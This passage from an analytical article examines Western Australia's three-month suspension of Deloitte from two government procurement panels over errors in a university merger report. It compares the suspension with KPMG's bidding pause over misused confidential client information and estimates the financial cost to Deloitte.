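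The director general must decide within three years of the conduct if it has not led to a conviction or penalty. If Deloitte made the errors in the second half of 2025, that period would end in the second half of 2028. The state could therefore still take further action after the suspension, which gives Deloitte a reason to settle even if it thinks it would win the refund dispute in court.

### KPMG's agreement to stop bidding

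Western Australia had restricted KPMG, another Big Four firm, five months before the suspension. KPMG agreed not to compete for new work with the state from 16 June 2026 until at least 30 September, according to the WA Government's *Procurement of goods and services from KPMG* (2026).

KPMG's suspension had a different cause. In March it became public that a whistleblower had accused KPMG staff of misusing clients' confidential information to win business. Staff had allegedly used board papers from Lendlease, a property company and long-time client, to support bids to audit the bank Westpac and the property firm Dexus. KPMG admitted that it had mishandled its internal investigation, and its chief executive and head of audit resigned, according to The Business Times' *Scandal-hit KPMG Australia will not bid for new federal work until end-September*.

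KPMG's pause was broader than Deloitte's suspension. It covered every new tender or quote from agencies bound by the Procurement Act, including quotes under the same two panels, and it stopped KPMG from joining another firm's bid as a subcontractor. Bids KPMG made before 16 June could go ahead. The state asked agencies to weigh the risk to their reputation before they awarded KPMG a contract from one of those bids or extended an existing contract.

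| | Deloitte, federal report | KPMG, Western Australia | Deloitte, merger report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | False references and an invented quotation | Misuse of confidential client information | Wrong references and cost totals |
| Money | A$97,587 repaid | None publicly claimed by the state | A$166,000 demanded |
| New work closed to the firm | None | All new tenders and quotes | Two panels |
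| Length | None | At least three and a half months | Three months |
| Decided by | | The state and KPMG together | The state |

The state was right to restrict KPMG more broadly than Deloitte. A government has to show its advisers confidential papers, and misusing them is a breach of trust. Officials can protect themselves from careless work by checking it, but they can't easily tell whether a firm is passing their information to its other clients.

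Deloitte's suspension is almost as long, which is more surprising. This may be because the two measures have different purposes. KPMG's pause kept it from taking new contracts while a federal review examined its governance and culture, and governments could extend the pause if the review took longer. No comparable investigation of Deloitte in Western Australia is publicly known. Deloitte's suspension looks more like a penalty, or pressure to pay, and it is unclear whether the firm could shorten it by returning the money.

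The agreement with KPMG may also have made Deloitte's suspension easier to impose. Officials had restricted a Big Four firm on the same two panels a few months earlier, so they knew that agencies could manage without one. In 2025 the federal government had recovered part of a fee from Deloitte but left it free to bid, and by late 2026 a refund alone may have looked weak.

Restrictions like these can last longer than governments first announce. The federal pause on KPMG was also due to end on 30 September, but by November it had been extended until at least February 2027, according to Head Topics' *KPMG cuts 230 jobs in consulting division amid whistleblower scandal fallout*. PwC, which had shared confidential government information with prospective clients, did not bid for new government contracts from April 2024 to July 2025, The Business Times reported.

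Western Australia may also have extended its own agreement with KPMG. If it did, two of the Big Four are unavailable for new work on these panels, leaving agencies with fewer large firms to choose from. The remaining firms could then raise their quotes, up to the panel's maximum hourly rates. Victoria allowed for this problem in its own pause on KPMG by letting the firm stay in some tenders that involved urgent work or specific expertise, according to Gulf News' *How a confidential data scandal pushed KPMG into a government contract crisis*. Western Australia has not publicly announced similar exceptions for Deloitte, though an agency could presumably ask for an exemption from the panel's buying rules.

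### What the suspension might cost Deloitte

There is no public figure for how much Deloitte earns from the two panels in three months, so outsiders can't properly estimate what the suspension would cost the firm. They could make a partial estimate by adding up Deloitte's contracts on the state's tender website, where agencies must record every contract worth A$50,000 or more. The state could make a proper estimate. Firms on the audit and financial advice panel must report all their sales under it every quarter, so officials probably knew roughly what the suspension would cost Deloitte on that panel.

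Dividing a year's total by four would probably overstate the income Deloitte loses from the suspension. Deloitte keeps the income from existing contracts if they continue, and an agency that prefers Deloitte can wait until the suspension ends. The three months also include Christmas and the Australian summer holidays, when governments tend to buy less.

The suspension would cost Deloitte more than the A$166,000 refund if it lost more than A$830,000 of new contracts, assuming a 20% profit margin on state work, a figure invented for this example. A loss of that size in three months is plausible for a Big Four firm that sells both financial advice and technology services to a state government. If Deloitte is holding out over the money alone, it may lose more than it saves, unless it expects to win most of the delayed work in March.

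KPMG's experience is a poor guide to the likely damage to Deloitte. KPMG cut about 360 jobs in August and another 230 in November, together 6% to 7% of its roughly 9,000 Australian staff. But it had lost access to new federal work and new work in several states, as well as private clients such as the bank Macquarie, while Deloitte has lost new work on two panels in one state. The harm to Deloitte's reputation could be larger than the lost fees, particularly if other governments start asking about its reports, but there is no good way to estimate it.

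### The position in early December 2026

By early December neither side had announced a payment. Deloitte had apparently made no public reply to the suspension, and the corrected report had not appeared, more than six weeks after the government asked for it. The delay is a little odd if the errors are as minor as Deloitte says, because correcting two totals and a list of references should take only days. Deloitte may be rechecking the whole report, or it may be holding back the corrected version until the two sides agree on the refund.

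The government is continuing with the merger plan. When the suspension became public, Sabine Winton, the education minister, defended the plan as long-term thinking, while people from Curtin and Murdoch protested on the steps of parliament. Times Higher Education reported that the steering committee would help "further interrogate the costs and benefits" for the business case. If the committee does this properly, the government will depend less on Deloitte's original figures, and the corrected report will matter less the later it arrives.

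If the suspension began when it became public, it will end in late February 2027. The state will have another chance to put pressure on Deloitte when the first term of the audit and financial advice panel ends, probably around the middle of 2027. That term is three years, and the panel replaced one that was due to expire in June 2024. When the term ends, the state can extend the agreements for two or four more years at its own discretion.
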